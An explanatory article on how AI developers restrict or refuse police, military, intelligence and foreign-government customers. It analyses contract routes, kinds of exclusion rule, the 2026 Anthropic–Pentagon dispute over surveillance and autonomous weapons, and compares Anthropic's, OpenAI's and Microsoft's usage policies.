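# Which customers AI companies refuse, and why: police, armed forces, intelligence agencies and foreign governments

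## Who counts as a customer, and the kinds of rule that exclude one

Companies that build large AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, attach conditions when they sell access to them. Most of these conditions prohibit particular uses by any customer, such as designing a nerve agent or running a phishing scheme, but some depend on who the customer is. A firm may refuse to serve police departments, or companies whose owners are based in a particular country, or it may serve an army but forbid it certain work. These rules mostly affect arms of a state (police, armed forces, intelligence agencies, foreign governments), along with foreign-owned companies. Firms have rewritten the conditions repeatedly since 2018, and in 2026 a dispute over them between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) became public.

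Refusing a police force as a customer takes more than a single act, because an officer can reach the same model by half a dozen routes. Different documents govern these routes, and on some of them the company that made the model has no contract with the officer's employer.

### The routes to a model

In the simplest case, a person opens an account on the app, Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, and contracts with Anthropic directly. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) cover products for individuals and include the company's usage policy. A usage policy, often called an acceptable use policy, is the published document that sets out what nobody may do with an AI company's models.

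Organisations often use a developer's AI models through its programming interface, or API, which lets their own software send text and images to the developer's machines and get answers back. In Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the "Customer" is the organisation that signs, and its "Users" are the people it serves. If a start-up sells police forces a shift-planning tool that runs on Claude, the start-up is the customer and the sergeant who plans the shifts is a user.

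Many buyers never deal with the developer because they go through a reseller, meaning a cloud company or contractor that supplies another company's model. Amazon Web Services (AWS) does this through Bedrock, and Google Cloud sells Anthropic's Claude alongside Google's own models. The developer still keeps some control. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock simplifies access with automatic enablement of serverless foundation models* (2025), customers must still submit a one-time usage form before they first use an Anthropic model, but can use most other providers' models immediately. Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring* places Claude under Anthropic's commercial terms, or under any other agreement the customer has with Anthropic.

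US government agencies often buy through a contractor. The federal version of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* is an agreement between the agency, Anthropic, and Carahsoft, a company that resells software to government. The agency places its order with Carahsoft, and if Anthropic's deal with Carahsoft ends, Anthropic has no duty to take the agency on as a direct customer. A contractor can also build a product with a model inside it, and the agency may then see the developer's name only in the small print.

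Secret work requires another means of access, because the computers that hold secret files are not connected to the public internet. Google sells a version of its cloud for these "air-gapped" networks, directly or through partners.

The last case is open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement. The developer has no account to close, so it has little besides the licence distributed with the files to exclude anyone. Even for ordinary software that customers install on their own systems, an open-source licence partly overrides OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) wherever the licence grants the customer more rights.

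### Which document prevails

Several documents usually apply at once to a buyer on any of these routes except the last. They include the usage policy, the terms of service that make it binding, a list of the countries the firm supports and, often, extra terms for particular services. A reseller may add a code of conduct, and a large customer may also have a negotiated contract or order form.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who reaches Claude through a commercial route, including app users, API developers, customers of cloud companies and resellers, and end users of products that include Claude. A company can also set different rules for different routes. In January 2024, OpenAI divided its prohibitions into a universal list, a list for builders and a list for its store of custom chatbots, as Bai (2024) recorded in *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs*.

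When documents conflict, OpenAI has a fixed ranking. In the agreement for US federal buyers, which the government's purchasing agency approved in April 2026, OpenAI puts the order form first, the service-specific terms second, the agreement itself third and the company's policies last. The usage policy is one of those policies. The general business agreement from OpenAI (2025) has the same ranking. So the document that outsiders read to find out what OpenAI forbids is the weakest of the four. If an order form allowed a customer to identify faces and the usage policy forbade it, the order form would win. (This matters only where there is a real conflict. If the order form doesn't mention faces, the usage policy stands.)

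When a customer buys through a reseller, OpenAI defines the order form as the document that the customer and the reseller sign. Read literally, this definition means that a document OpenAI never signed takes precedence over its usage policy. OpenAI's separate contract with the reseller presumably stops the reseller from promising too much.

Anthropic's commercial terms contain no such ranking. They make the usage policy and the list of supported countries part of the contract. Apart from Anthropic's own updates, changes must be in writing and signed by both parties. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* override the main terms for the service they cover.

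When a company tightens its usage policy, some of its government customers may still be working under an earlier version. Anthropic can change the commercial terms for an ordinary business customer on 30 days' notice. But a federal agency that buys through Carahsoft keeps the usage policy that was in force when its order began, unless it buys more in the meantime, and Anthropic has agreed to negotiate if the agency considers a later version a material change. OpenAI needs a federal customer's signature before a material change takes effect. An agency that OpenAI suspends for breaking its policies can challenge the suspension through the government's contract-disputes procedure.

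Customers who get a model through a cloud company usually have to satisfy both the model seller's rules and the cloud company's, so in effect the strictest rule determines who is excluded. Anthropic requires customers who come through a cloud company to obey that company's policies as well as its own. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* warns that a model's seller may have its own licence on top of AWS's terms.

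### Kinds of rule, and some things that resemble them

A use-based rule restricts what customers do with a model, regardless of who they are. For example, OpenAI lets no customer use its image features to help identify a person, whether the customer is a detective or a private individual.

A customer-based rule excludes customers because of who they are, whatever they want to do. Such rules are harder to find in usage policies. Anthropic states that its prohibitions do not categorically exclude any industry or line of business. Customer-based rules are more common in clauses about geography. OpenAI, for example, bars customers from using its service, or offering it to others, outside the countries on its list, however harmless the work.

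A combined rule forbids a named use to a named kind of customer. Despite its disclaimer, Anthropic has one, which bars anyone from using its models to identify content to censor on behalf of a government organisation. Ordinary content moderation is still allowed, so a web forum may have Claude flag posts for removal, but a ministry may not. A few words can separate a combined rule from a customer-based one. Microsoft told PYMNTS, in *Microsoft Bans Police Use of AI Service for Facial Recognition*, that it had accidentally left out "for facial recognition purposes" when updating its code of conduct for OpenAI's models. The omission turned a limit on US police departments into a ban on them.

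A rule that restricts a use can also affect mainly one group of customers. Anthropic forbids everyone to use its models to make or suggest decisions about whom to investigate, arrest or prosecute. Hardly anyone outside police forces, prosecutors' offices, courts and their suppliers makes such decisions, so the rule affects these customers almost as if it had named them.

A tailored exception is a negotiated contract term that lets a chosen customer do what the usage policy forbids to others. Anthropic may agree such terms with "certain governmental customers", fitted to their public mission and legal powers, if it judges the remaining restrictions and safeguards adequate. This differs from vetted access, a programme that opens a restricted model or capability to customers whose identity and purpose the firm has checked. One example is Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, for people whose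 security work triggers the model's safeguards. Anyone eligible can apply without renegotiating a contract.

Several other things keep customers out and are easy to confuse with these rules. One is a legal ban, which leaves the firm no choice. Firms sometimes copy such bans into their contracts. OpenAI, for example, excludes anyone on the US government's lists of restricted parties, which include the Treasury's sanctions list and the Commerce Department's Entity List. The law would bind OpenAI even without that clause. A separate clause covers the list of supported countries, which OpenAI can change.

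A refusal by the model is different again because it applies to only one request. Anthropic runs real-time safeguards that may block an answer, and tells users that a block does not by itself mean they have broken the policy. But a model that receives a photograph and a question often has no way to identify who will act on the reply, so it may well answer a request that the policy forbids.

A firm may also decide, for commercial reasons, not to bid for a contract. It can skip a police tender without publishing anything and change its mind next quarter, and the police may still get the same model from a reseller. A firm doesn't need a rule to drop an existing customer either. Anthropic, for example, can end an ordinary commercial contract with 30 days' notice and without giving a reason.

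### One worry, written four ways

Halden, an invented firm, sells a model that can compare faces. It worries about covert identification, which means putting a name to a stranger's face without that person's knowledge. Four would-be buyers each want the model for routine office work and for a project involving faces. A city police force in Halden's own country wants to match street-camera footage against custody photographs. A shop's security contractor wants to check shoppers against a file of past shoplifters. A foreign interior ministry, which runs its country's police, wants the names of people at a demonstration. A university laboratory wants to measure how often face matching goes wrong, using volunteers who have signed consent forms.

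Halden's lawyers try four drafts:

- As a customer-based rule: "No police force, and no ministry in charge of one, may use the model."
- As a use-based rule: "No one may use the model to identify a person by face without that person's consent."
- As a combined rule: "No police force in this country may use the model to identify a person by face."
- As a tailored exception: the use-based rule stays in the usage policy, and a separate contract lets the city police match faces in kidnapping cases, with a judge's order.

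| What each may do | Customer-based | Use-based | Combined | Use-based with exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City police force | Nothing | Office work | Office work | Office work, and faces in kidnapping cases |
| Shop's security contractor | Everything | Office work | Everything | Office work |
| Foreign interior ministry | Nothing | Office work | Everything | Office work |
| University laboratory | Everything | Everything | Everything | Everything |

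The customer-based draft stops the police from typing up minutes but lets the security contractor do what Halden feared. The combined draft is the narrowest. On its own it looks perverse, because it doesn't exclude the foreign ministry with its list of demonstrators. It makes more sense when added to a use-based rule, where it can close off an exception. Microsoft does something like this. Its customers may not identify people by their faces unless Microsoft has approved them for looser filtering or monitoring, and the separate rule on US police has no such exception.

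The use-based draft accepts all four customers and excludes only certain work, so its effect depends on its exact wording. Deleting "without that person's consent" would rule out the laboratory's study even if every subject had volunteered. OpenAI's actual clause on identifying people has no consent exception. The tailored exception benefits only the city police. Someone reading Halden's usage policy would see no difference between the second and fourth columns, because the kidnapping clause is in a contract that outsiders may never see.

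### "By or for"

The table assumes that Halden knows who its customer is. But the city police could hire the security contractor to analyze the street footage for them. The contractor would buy the model and its analysts would use it, and the police would get the names. The customer-based draft would not count this as use by a police force, and the combined draft would fail in the same way.

Contracts differ on which of these parties is "the customer". In Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms*, "Customer" means the partner when a partner resells the system. In Anthropic's terms for agencies that buy through Carahsoft, it means the agency. OpenAI has a separate term, "End User", for anyone who works under the customer's account or uses an application the customer has built. Its definition of a government entity includes any employee or official.

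Companies deal with this by naming the beneficiary as well as the user. Microsoft forbids facial recognition "by or for" a state or local police department in the United States. OpenAI supplies its services to a government body for use by that body "or on its behalf", and it bars customers from using them in an embargoed country or for the benefit of one. If Halden writes "by or for a police force" into its drafts, that wording excludes the street-footage job. It is less clear whether it applies when the contractor catches a thief for the shop and the shop passes the name to the police, or when a police grant pays for the laboratory's study.

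## The reasons firms give for refusing or accepting a customer

Firms rarely publish a full argument for turning a customer away. Their reasons are scattered across blog posts, staff letters, an investor prospectus and emails that surfaced in a lawsuit, and people on both sides tend to give several at once. It helps to separate these reasons because they support different kinds of rule. A sound argument for limiting a use may not justify excluding any customer.

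Much of the evidence comes from a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Over the winter of 2025–26, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic accept an "any lawful use" clause, a contract term that lets a government customer use a model for whatever the law permits. Anthropic insisted on limiting the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. In response, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a finding that a supplier endangers national security systems. Such a finding can bar the supplier from defence work.

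### Power

A model's errors and its users' abuses do more harm when the customer can lawfully arrest, spy on or kill people. A false face match may get someone thrown out of a shop, but it can get them locked up if the police act on it. The Internet Governance Project, a research group on internet policy, notes that police departments which relied too heavily on facial recognition have repeatedly arrested the wrong people.

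But these customers also face checks that a shop doesn't, such as warrants, courts and legislative committees. So the argument holds only if those checks don't cover what AI makes possible. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made that case in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). US agencies can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. Each record reveals little by itself, but a powerful model can assemble millions of them into a picture of anybody's life.

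OpenAI defended its contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), saying that the Pentagon regards mass domestic surveillance as illegal and had no plans for it, and that existing law already restricts it heavily. Two days after publishing this defence, OpenAI announced extra contract language against tracking Americans with commercially acquired data, which suggests the law alone had not settled the question. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*, Scott Alexander worried that a supplier that suspected an illegal use probably could not challenge it in court, because everything about it would be classified.

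If the power argument is sound, it supports a rule based on both use and customer, barring dangerous uses by the customers who can do the most damage with them. It doesn't justify stopping a police force from using AI to type up minutes, or protecting only Americans. Brianna Rosen, in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, points out that neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's agreement prohibits mass surveillance of foreigners, who are just as exposed to a mistaken or abusive spy agency and have fewer legal protections against an American one.

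### Compulsion

Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) contains the clearest case for excluding customers because of who they are. It defends an ownership rule, a rule that excludes a company because of who owns it, wherever it operates. The steps are roughly these:

1. An authoritarian state such as China can legally require companies under its control to share data or cooperate with its intelligence services.
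2. Those companies find it hard to resist, wherever they operate and whatever their staff would prefer.
3. A foreign subsidiary that buys Claude could therefore build things with it that end up serving that state's army or spies.

A use-based rule doesn't help much here, because the subsidiary may sincerely promise to use Claude only for, say, logistics software, and then receive an order that overrides it. If the premises hold, the firm has to exclude the subsidiary.

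The first premise is also true of the United States. In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, warned Anthropic that he might invoke the Defense Production Act to obtain Claude without the two limits. The act lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defence. President Trump then threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the phase-out of its products. Fortune (2026) reported that by June Anthropic was sending technical staff to Washington to argue against an export control on its models. An interior ministry in Europe could apply Anthropic's three-step argument to an American company and reach the same conclusion.

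Anyone defending the argument has to defend its second premise. Anthropic publicly refused and sued. In August, the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in its favour on most claims (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). Anthropic lost a related case in September before the federal appeals court in Washington, but it is still selling Claude. So a US company can contest an order, though it faces consequences for doing so. Anthropic assumes in its post that companies under Chinese control mostly can't. This is plausible, but the post names no company that a state has compelled. A narrower argument, limited to states whose orders a company cannot contest and whose aims the seller opposes, still supports an ownership rule. That argument depends on a judgement about regimes, not just on whether a law allows compulsion.

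### Reliability

Amodei objects to fully autonomous weapons mostly on engineering grounds. He wrote that today's leading models are not reliable enough to select and engage targets with no human involved, and that a mistake could kill soldiers or civilians. Anthropic made a similar point about surveillance in its emails to the Pentagon, saying that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user had intended.

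One objection is that the customer can judge a model's reliability for itself. Cloud companies and the Pentagon test each new Claude model before anyone uses it in operations, and a Pentagon directive requires rigorous testing of autonomous weapons. The Internet Governance Project adds that Anthropic's term for these weapons is imprecise, because no weapon yet decides to kill entirely on its own. Amodei replied in a January email that Anthropic based its proposals on knowing how its own models fail and was not second-guessing military operations. Developers probably know more than a buyer about a model's odd failures, though they know less about the battlefield. Amodei offered joint research to improve reliability, but says the Pentagon did not take up the offer.

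If a model is too unreliable to fire missiles, a firm has reason to refuse that use to every customer. It can still sell the model to an army for other work, such as summarising reports, which the model may do well. The reliability objection is also temporary. Amodei himself wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical" to national defence, and a firm that still objects to them once a model passes the tests needs another reason.

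OpenAI says it initially held back from classified work because its safeguards and systems weren't ready. That is a reason to delay such work rather than rule it out, and the delay ended in February 2026.

### Complicity

One reason for refusing a customer is that people who knowingly help with a wrong share the blame for it, even if the tool works perfectly and somebody else would have supplied it. In 2018 anonymous Microsoft employees objected on these grounds to their work being used to "aid profiling, surveillance, or killing", as MSPoweruser reported. Amodei gave the same kind of reason when he said Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree to the Pentagon's demand.

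Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, answered in *Microsoft response* (2018) that the people who defend the country need and deserve the company's support, and that employees with objections could ask to move to other projects. Smith was thus denying that the work is wrong. Letting employees move addresses their consciences but not the company's, since Microsoft would still deliver the product. Others argue that citizens owe the military more than obedience to the law. Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten that the social contract is just the laws and the Constitution, which include freedom of contract and of conscience, and that nobody has a further duty to act against their conscience. Alexander added that if the Pentagon found a law that compelled Anthropic, the company should either obey it or disobey openly and accept the punishment.

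The extent of a firm's complicity depends on what it sells. An objection to a targeting tool covers only that tool. But the project that most worried Microsoft's staff was JEDI, a contract to rebuild the Pentagon's computing from headquarters down to support for troops in the field. Nobody can say in advance which part of such infrastructure will help to kill someone, and the same is true of general-purpose models. The Internet Governance Project observes that intelligence agencies want the same qualities that attract careful civilian users to Claude, such as strong analysis and the option to run it on the customer's own servers. Someone who thinks the customer's main business is wrong, and who can't separate the harmless uses from the rest, therefore has a real argument for a customer-based rule, but someone who objects only to certain operations does not.

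### Legal duty, staff and money

Sanctions law bars firms from serving some customers, but some firms also have a looser legal duty. Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), says that as a public benefit corporation it must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty gives directors legal cover to turn down revenue but doesn't specify which customers to refuse, and Anthropic served intelligence and defence agencies for years under it.

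The remaining reasons concern the firm's own interests. Dealing with a customer may cause the firm to lose staff, reputation or other customers. In 2018 Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, after staff protested. Firms seldom give these reasons in public announcements, since they sound weaker than principle, but they have to discuss them in documents for investors. According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic warns in its prospectus of "significant reputational harm" from the Pentagon dispute however the litigation ends, and of customers who may delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection.

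Refusing the customer harmed the firm in that case, whereas accepting would have harmed Google. An argument from reputation therefore supports whichever rule does the firm the least harm at the time, and a firm that relies on it alone should expect to rewrite its policy when a different rule would do less harm.

### Who should decide on defence

The leading argument for acceptance begins with a premise Anthropic accepts, that in a democracy elected leaders and their appointees make military decisions. Hegseth argued from this that a supplier that adds limits beyond the law takes some of those decisions for itself. He accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and contrasted the commander-in-chief and the American people with "unelected tech executives".

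Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research, said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders expected the Pentagon to call them in real time for permission to go beyond a limit. An officer in the middle of an operation would have good reason to find that intolerable. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations apart from its usage policies, and noted that Anthropic cannot see, alter or shut down the models it has delivered. But a contractual limit can still make an officer hesitate, even if the supplier cannot shut down the model.

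Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court that the government can simply not buy from the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Judge Rita Lin had made a similar point in March, writing that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*.

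That argument is right about a buyer who has not yet bought, but it is less convincing once a military depends on the product. The appeals judges gave that dependence a lot of weight. In April they declined to suspend the designation, weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during a war, as quoted by MeriTalk. In September the majority upheld the designation because weighing the risks of new technology was the Secretary's job, and one judge dissented, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

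Letting elected governments decide is also different from letting the Pentagon decide. An "any lawful use" clause holds the customer only to limits set by law, and Rosen notes that some of the relevant limits aren't law, such as the directive on testing autonomous weapons, which is internal Pentagon policy. OpenAI negotiated its terms in private, with no congressional oversight, so its approach was hardly more democratic than Anthropic's. Rosen concludes that contracts cannot replace public rules, which counts against both sides.

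In its strongest form, the argument implies that a firm selling to its own elected government should add no limits of its own, but not that the firm has to sell. The argument doesn't cover unelected governments. It seems to require the same deference to elected governments abroad, which US firms have not offered as a general rule.

### The best tools

Smith wrote in 2018 that America's defenders should have "access to the nation's best technology", and OpenAI said nearly the same in 2026, adding that potential adversaries are building AI into their own systems. Amodei agrees. His statement opens with the importance of using AI to defend democracies and lists planning, intelligence analysis and cyber operations among Claude's military uses. The firms all accept this argument for serving the Pentagon, but they disagree over whether it justifies a few specific uses.

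The Pentagon worried that a limit that looks harmless today may block something urgent later, because nobody can predict the next battle. The Internet Governance Project, which criticises both sides, reports that autonomous detection and strike systems in Ukraine hit targets three to four times as often, with fewer casualties. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, quoted by Rosen, states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Anthropic replied that, to its knowledge, its two exceptions had not affected a single government mission, but the Pentagon was concerned about future missions. On the other hand, a military doesn't have the best tool if the model it relies on is unreliable. The Internet Governance Project also warns of automation bias, the tendency of people to defer to a machine, which would mean fewer officers catch its mistakes.

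If democracies should have the best models to stay ahead of authoritarian rivals, then firms should sell to democratic governments and also keep those models from the rivals. Anthropic draws the second conclusion when it excludes Chinese-owned companies.

### "Someone else will sell"

One argument for accepting a customer is that refusal achieves nothing, because the customer will buy the same thing from a competitor and the firm that refused will only lose money. Hegseth told Anthropic on February 24, 2026 that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised concerns like Anthropic's. The Internet Governance Project makes the argument with regret, as a reason why a principled company can't maintain limits on its own.

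The months before that meeting are an unusually good test, because Claude had almost no competition on the networks that hold classified files. Anthropic was the first leading developer to put its models on those networks. Alexander had heard that Claude was still the only model properly integrated, and that Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, was present but not good enough. The Pentagon later described its own position as "single-threaded to one AI provider".

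OpenAI reached its agreement as the replacement vendor on February 27, the day Anthropic's deadline ran out, but replacing the model took much longer. Trump gave the Pentagon and similar agencies six months to phase Claude out, and the Internet Governance Project says the military used it in the attack on Iran on February 28. By mid-June, the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other models, Fortune reported. The claim was therefore wrong in February but mostly right by the summer.

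The substitutes were still imperfect. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with strong cybersecurity skills. According to news reports cited by the district court, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to deploy it, weeks after the president had told every agency to stop using the company's technology.

It is harder to tell whether Anthropic's refusal changed what the next vendor, OpenAI, agreed to sell. OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" but published three "red lines", two of which match Anthropic's. A US official, Jeremy Lewin, said that OpenAI and xAI had taken the same compromise that Anthropic rejected, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*. If so, Anthropic's refusal changed little in the first draft of OpenAI's agreement. OpenAI added language on surveillance a few days into a very public row, which may have contributed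 to the change, though OpenAI said only that it wanted its principles to be clear.

Refusing can therefore delay a customer when the refusing firm is ahead of its competitors and substitutes are slow to install. Otherwise, another supplier will probably step in, but that is a poor principle for deciding whom to sell to. It would equally justify selling to an embargoed ministry with a second supplier, and none of these firms accepts that. It also doesn't answer the Microsoft employees, who didn't want to be the ones who helped.

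### A supplier in the room

Smith also argued in 2018 that withdrawing from the military market would reduce Microsoft's chance to shape the public debate on how to use the technology responsibly. OpenAI expects more practical influence from its plans to involve its own security-cleared engineers and safety researchers in the deployment and to join a Pentagon working group with other developers and cloud companies.

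Anthropic's experience gives this argument mixed support. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic got its limits into the Pentagon's original terms. But it could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model, so it could not tell whether anyone kept to those limits. Being a supplier also made it riskier for Anthropic to defend the limits publicly in 2026. In his memorandum justifying the designation, Michael cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as part of the risk. A company with no contract could have published the same essays and given the same interviews at less risk. This kind of influence seems to depend on the customer still wanting to please the supplier.

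The argument for accepting a customer in order to influence it also depends on the firm being able to supervise how its model is used. OpenAI's deal keeps the model in a cloud where the company runs its own safety software, which allows more supervision than a contract clause alone. A firm that accepts a customer for the sake of influence should insist on terms that provide it, and should be ready to leave when those terms stop working. The argument supports conditional service with limits on use, but gives little support to an unconditional sale.

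### What the money and the timing suggest about motive

Bad motives affect how long a firm will stick to an argument, even though they don't make the argument false. Microsoft's reasons are the easiest to discount because Smith published them while the company was bidding for the JEDI contract, worth $10 billion according to The Register (2018). The reasons may well have been sincere, but a bidder would have wanted to give them anyway.

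Anthropic lost little revenue when it lost its Pentagon contract, which was worth up to $200 million over two years, or at most $100 million a year. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) puts the company's run-rate revenue, meaning recent sales scaled up to a full year, at $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $47 billion in late May 2026. Futurum cautions that Anthropic's accounting inflates such figures relative to some rivals'. The contract was therefore about 1% of revenue when the dispute began and about 0.2% a few months later.

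Hegseth had threatened the designation three days before the deadline, but his announcement went further and ordered every military contractor to stop doing any business with Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026), referring to investors' money, pointed out that this, taken literally, included Nvidia, whose chips Anthropic can't do without. Anthropic knew of the threatened designation when it refused, which is decent evidence that it meant what it said. The damage turned out smaller than the announcement implied. A week later, Amodei told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the formal letter left the vast majority of them unaffected.

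Anthropic has acted on more than principle, though. It had already permitted the Pentagon to do things its ordinary policy restricted, including offensive cyber operations, and during the talks it agreed to drop most of the remaining limits. The two it kept were presumably the ones it cared about most. It also appears to have had mixed motives for its ownership rule. Amodei says that cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party cost several hundred million dollars in revenue, more than the Pentagon contract's maximum value. But in announcing the rule, Anthropic also objected that such firms could copy Claude's abilities by training on its answers and then compete with American companies.

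OpenAI's timing also invites suspicion. It had judged itself unready for classified work, then decided it was ready on the day its main rival in that work lost the business. OpenAI says that it wanted to calm relations between the Pentagon and the industry, that it asked for the same terms to be open to every developer, and that it told the government Anthropic should not be designated a risk. Those requests would be odd if OpenAI only wanted to take a competitor's place, though it gave up little by making them.

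The government's reasons shifted too. The Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's limits in July 2025, after giving the company a top-secret facility clearance. In a March 2026 memorandum, Michael described Anthropic as a hostile party that might disable or alter its model during a war. In court the government backed away from most of those claims and relied on a loss of trust. On March 4, the day Anthropic received the letter designating it a risk, Michael was still negotiating a contract with Amodei and emailed him that they were "very close here". The district court concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of a critic. The evidence that the underlying demand was sincere is stronger. On January 9, seven weeks before the break, Hegseth called for an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services, and the Pentagon asked the same of OpenAI.

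## What the published rules of the main firms say

Anthropic and OpenAI both rewrote their usage policies in the autumn of 2026, weeks after a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Anthropic published its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) on October 8, and the new policy took effect on November 12. OpenAI published its revision on October 21, and it took effect on November 20, according to the changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026). Microsoft sells OpenAI's models under its own code of conduct for business AI services, version 2.0 of which dates from April 2025.

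None of the three firms refuses police forces, armies or spy agencies outright. Anthropic forbids a long list of acts, including some that few besides states would attempt. OpenAI requires its approval for security work. Microsoft has no special rules for most government work, but it does for police who want to use facial recognition.

In the table, "named" means the firm explicitly mentions the customer or its line of work. "Reached" means the firm forbids something such a customer would probably want to do, without mentioning the customer.

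| Customer | Anthropic (November 2026) | OpenAI (November 2026) | Microsoft (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police | Named by purpose: no law enforcement decisions or monitoring in investigations; legal research allowed | Named by purpose: law enforcement needs approval | Named: limits on facial recognition |
| Armed forces | Reached through forbidden uses: weapons, targeting, battlefield management | Named by purpose: national security needs approval | Not mentioned |
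| Intelligence agencies | Reached through a forbidden use: tracking without consent | Named by purpose: intelligence needs approval | Reached through a forbidden use: ongoing surveillance without consent |
| Foreign governments | Named in a prohibition: no censorship for any government | Not mentioned in the policy; separate principles favour the US and its allies | Named only in a permission, for governments under independent courts |
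| Excluded countries | Named in a separate policy, along with companies controlled from them | Named in a separate list | Not mentioned in the code |

Only two prohibitions in the three documents depend purely on who the customer is, and both are Anthropic's. One bars giving anyone access in breach of its supported-regions policy, and the other bars giving access to a person or organisation the company has already banned. Three more rules depend on both the customer and the use: Anthropic's on censorship for a government, which the first section described, and Microsoft's two on police and facial recognition. OpenAI has a fourth in its separate principles, where surveillance counts as "domestic" only if a government does it to people under its own jurisdiction.

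The firms' rules permit some uses by state customers as well as forbidding others. Anthropic lets law enforcement agencies and courts do legal research. Microsoft allows governments to draw conclusions about people that it does not allow companies to draw. The rules mostly restrict uses rather than customers, and they make exceptions for some of the customers most likely to want the restricted uses.

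### One police force, three firms

Suppose a US city police force takes the same four requests to each firm. It wants to summarise witness statements, rank suspects in the order it should investigate them, search last week's street footage for a wanted man's face, and read a suspect's emotions from an interview video.

Police need OpenAI's permission to use its models to summarize witness statements. OpenAI forbids use for "national security, law enforcement, or intelligence purposes without our review and approval", and such a summary plainly serves a law enforcement purpose. Payroll for the same officers probably doesn't, though OpenAI has not defined the boundary between office work and law enforcement. Neither Anthropic nor Microsoft has a rule against the summaries, so police don't need to ask either company for permission.

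The firms differ more sharply on ranking suspects. Anthropic forbids customers to "make or suggest" decisions about whom to investigate, and the word "suggest" rules out the usual defence that a detective makes the final choice. OpenAI and Microsoft accept that defence up to a point. Both forbid predicting crime from a person's traits or profile alone. Their wording resembles the EU's AI Act, and Microsoft says it designed its code to align with the Act. But Microsoft exempts systems that help a human assess someone's part in a crime, if the assessment is already based on verifiable facts. OpenAI wants human review of high-stakes police decisions. The request could pass if it had approval and a detective really did review the list.

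All three firms would refuse the face search. Anthropic's rule on tracking people without their consent covers "analysis of previously collected data" as well as live monitoring, and gives facial recognition as an example. (That phrase also covers the purchased location records that worried Amodei.) Microsoft forbids facial recognition by or for state and local police in the United States. OpenAI's usage policy forbids only live identification in public places and face databases built without consent, so it might allow comparing old footage with a single photograph. But OpenAI's service terms bar all customers from using its image features to identify a person.

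The firms differ in how broadly they ban using AI to infer emotions. Microsoft forbids everyone to infer them from faces, movements or speech. Anthropic allows it only for medical or safety reasons, and an interrogation probably wouldn't qualify. OpenAI's specific ban covers only workplaces and schools, so it wouldn't apply to police questioning a suspect, but its broader rule against classifying people by their biometric data may.

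Anthropic would therefore refuse three of the four requests and Microsoft two. OpenAI would refuse at least one and require its approval for the rest. Which firm is strictest for a police force depends on whether the force cares more about using AI for paperwork or on suspects.

The rules also depend on the police force. Microsoft's ban doesn't cover federal agencies or foreign forces, which can apply for Microsoft's approval like any other customer. But Microsoft forbids all law enforcement bodies worldwide from running live face matching on body cameras or dashboard cameras "in the wild".

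### Armies and spies

Anthropic forbids the development or operation of software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement", as well as putting weapons on drones. A defence ministry in a country allied to the United States therefore could not use Claude to build or run software that helps choose targets, but it could use Claude to translate documents or plan barracks repairs. The policy's only direct mention of the military is a ban on interfering with the operation of military bases.

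Read alone, OpenAI's usage policy looks just as strict. It forbids "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons", which would stop the ministry from drafting a tender for rifles. But OpenAI's published principles for national security partnerships do not rule out targeting as a category. OpenAI promises "heightened scrutiny" for systems that automate much of the targeting process, and it requires humans to decide what type of target a system may engage, for how long, over what area and under what constraints. Humans need not approve each action that the system then takes. A customer therefore needs OpenAI's approval for uses that the policy forbids but the principles leave open.

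Of the three texts, Microsoft's code is the least clear about what the ministry may do. It does not mention weapons, but it forbids any use that "can inflict harm on individuals", which, read literally, excludes all weapons. Microsoft can hardly intend that, because another clause requires human oversight of applications that may cause physical harm, and there would be little need for that clause if the first already banned them all.

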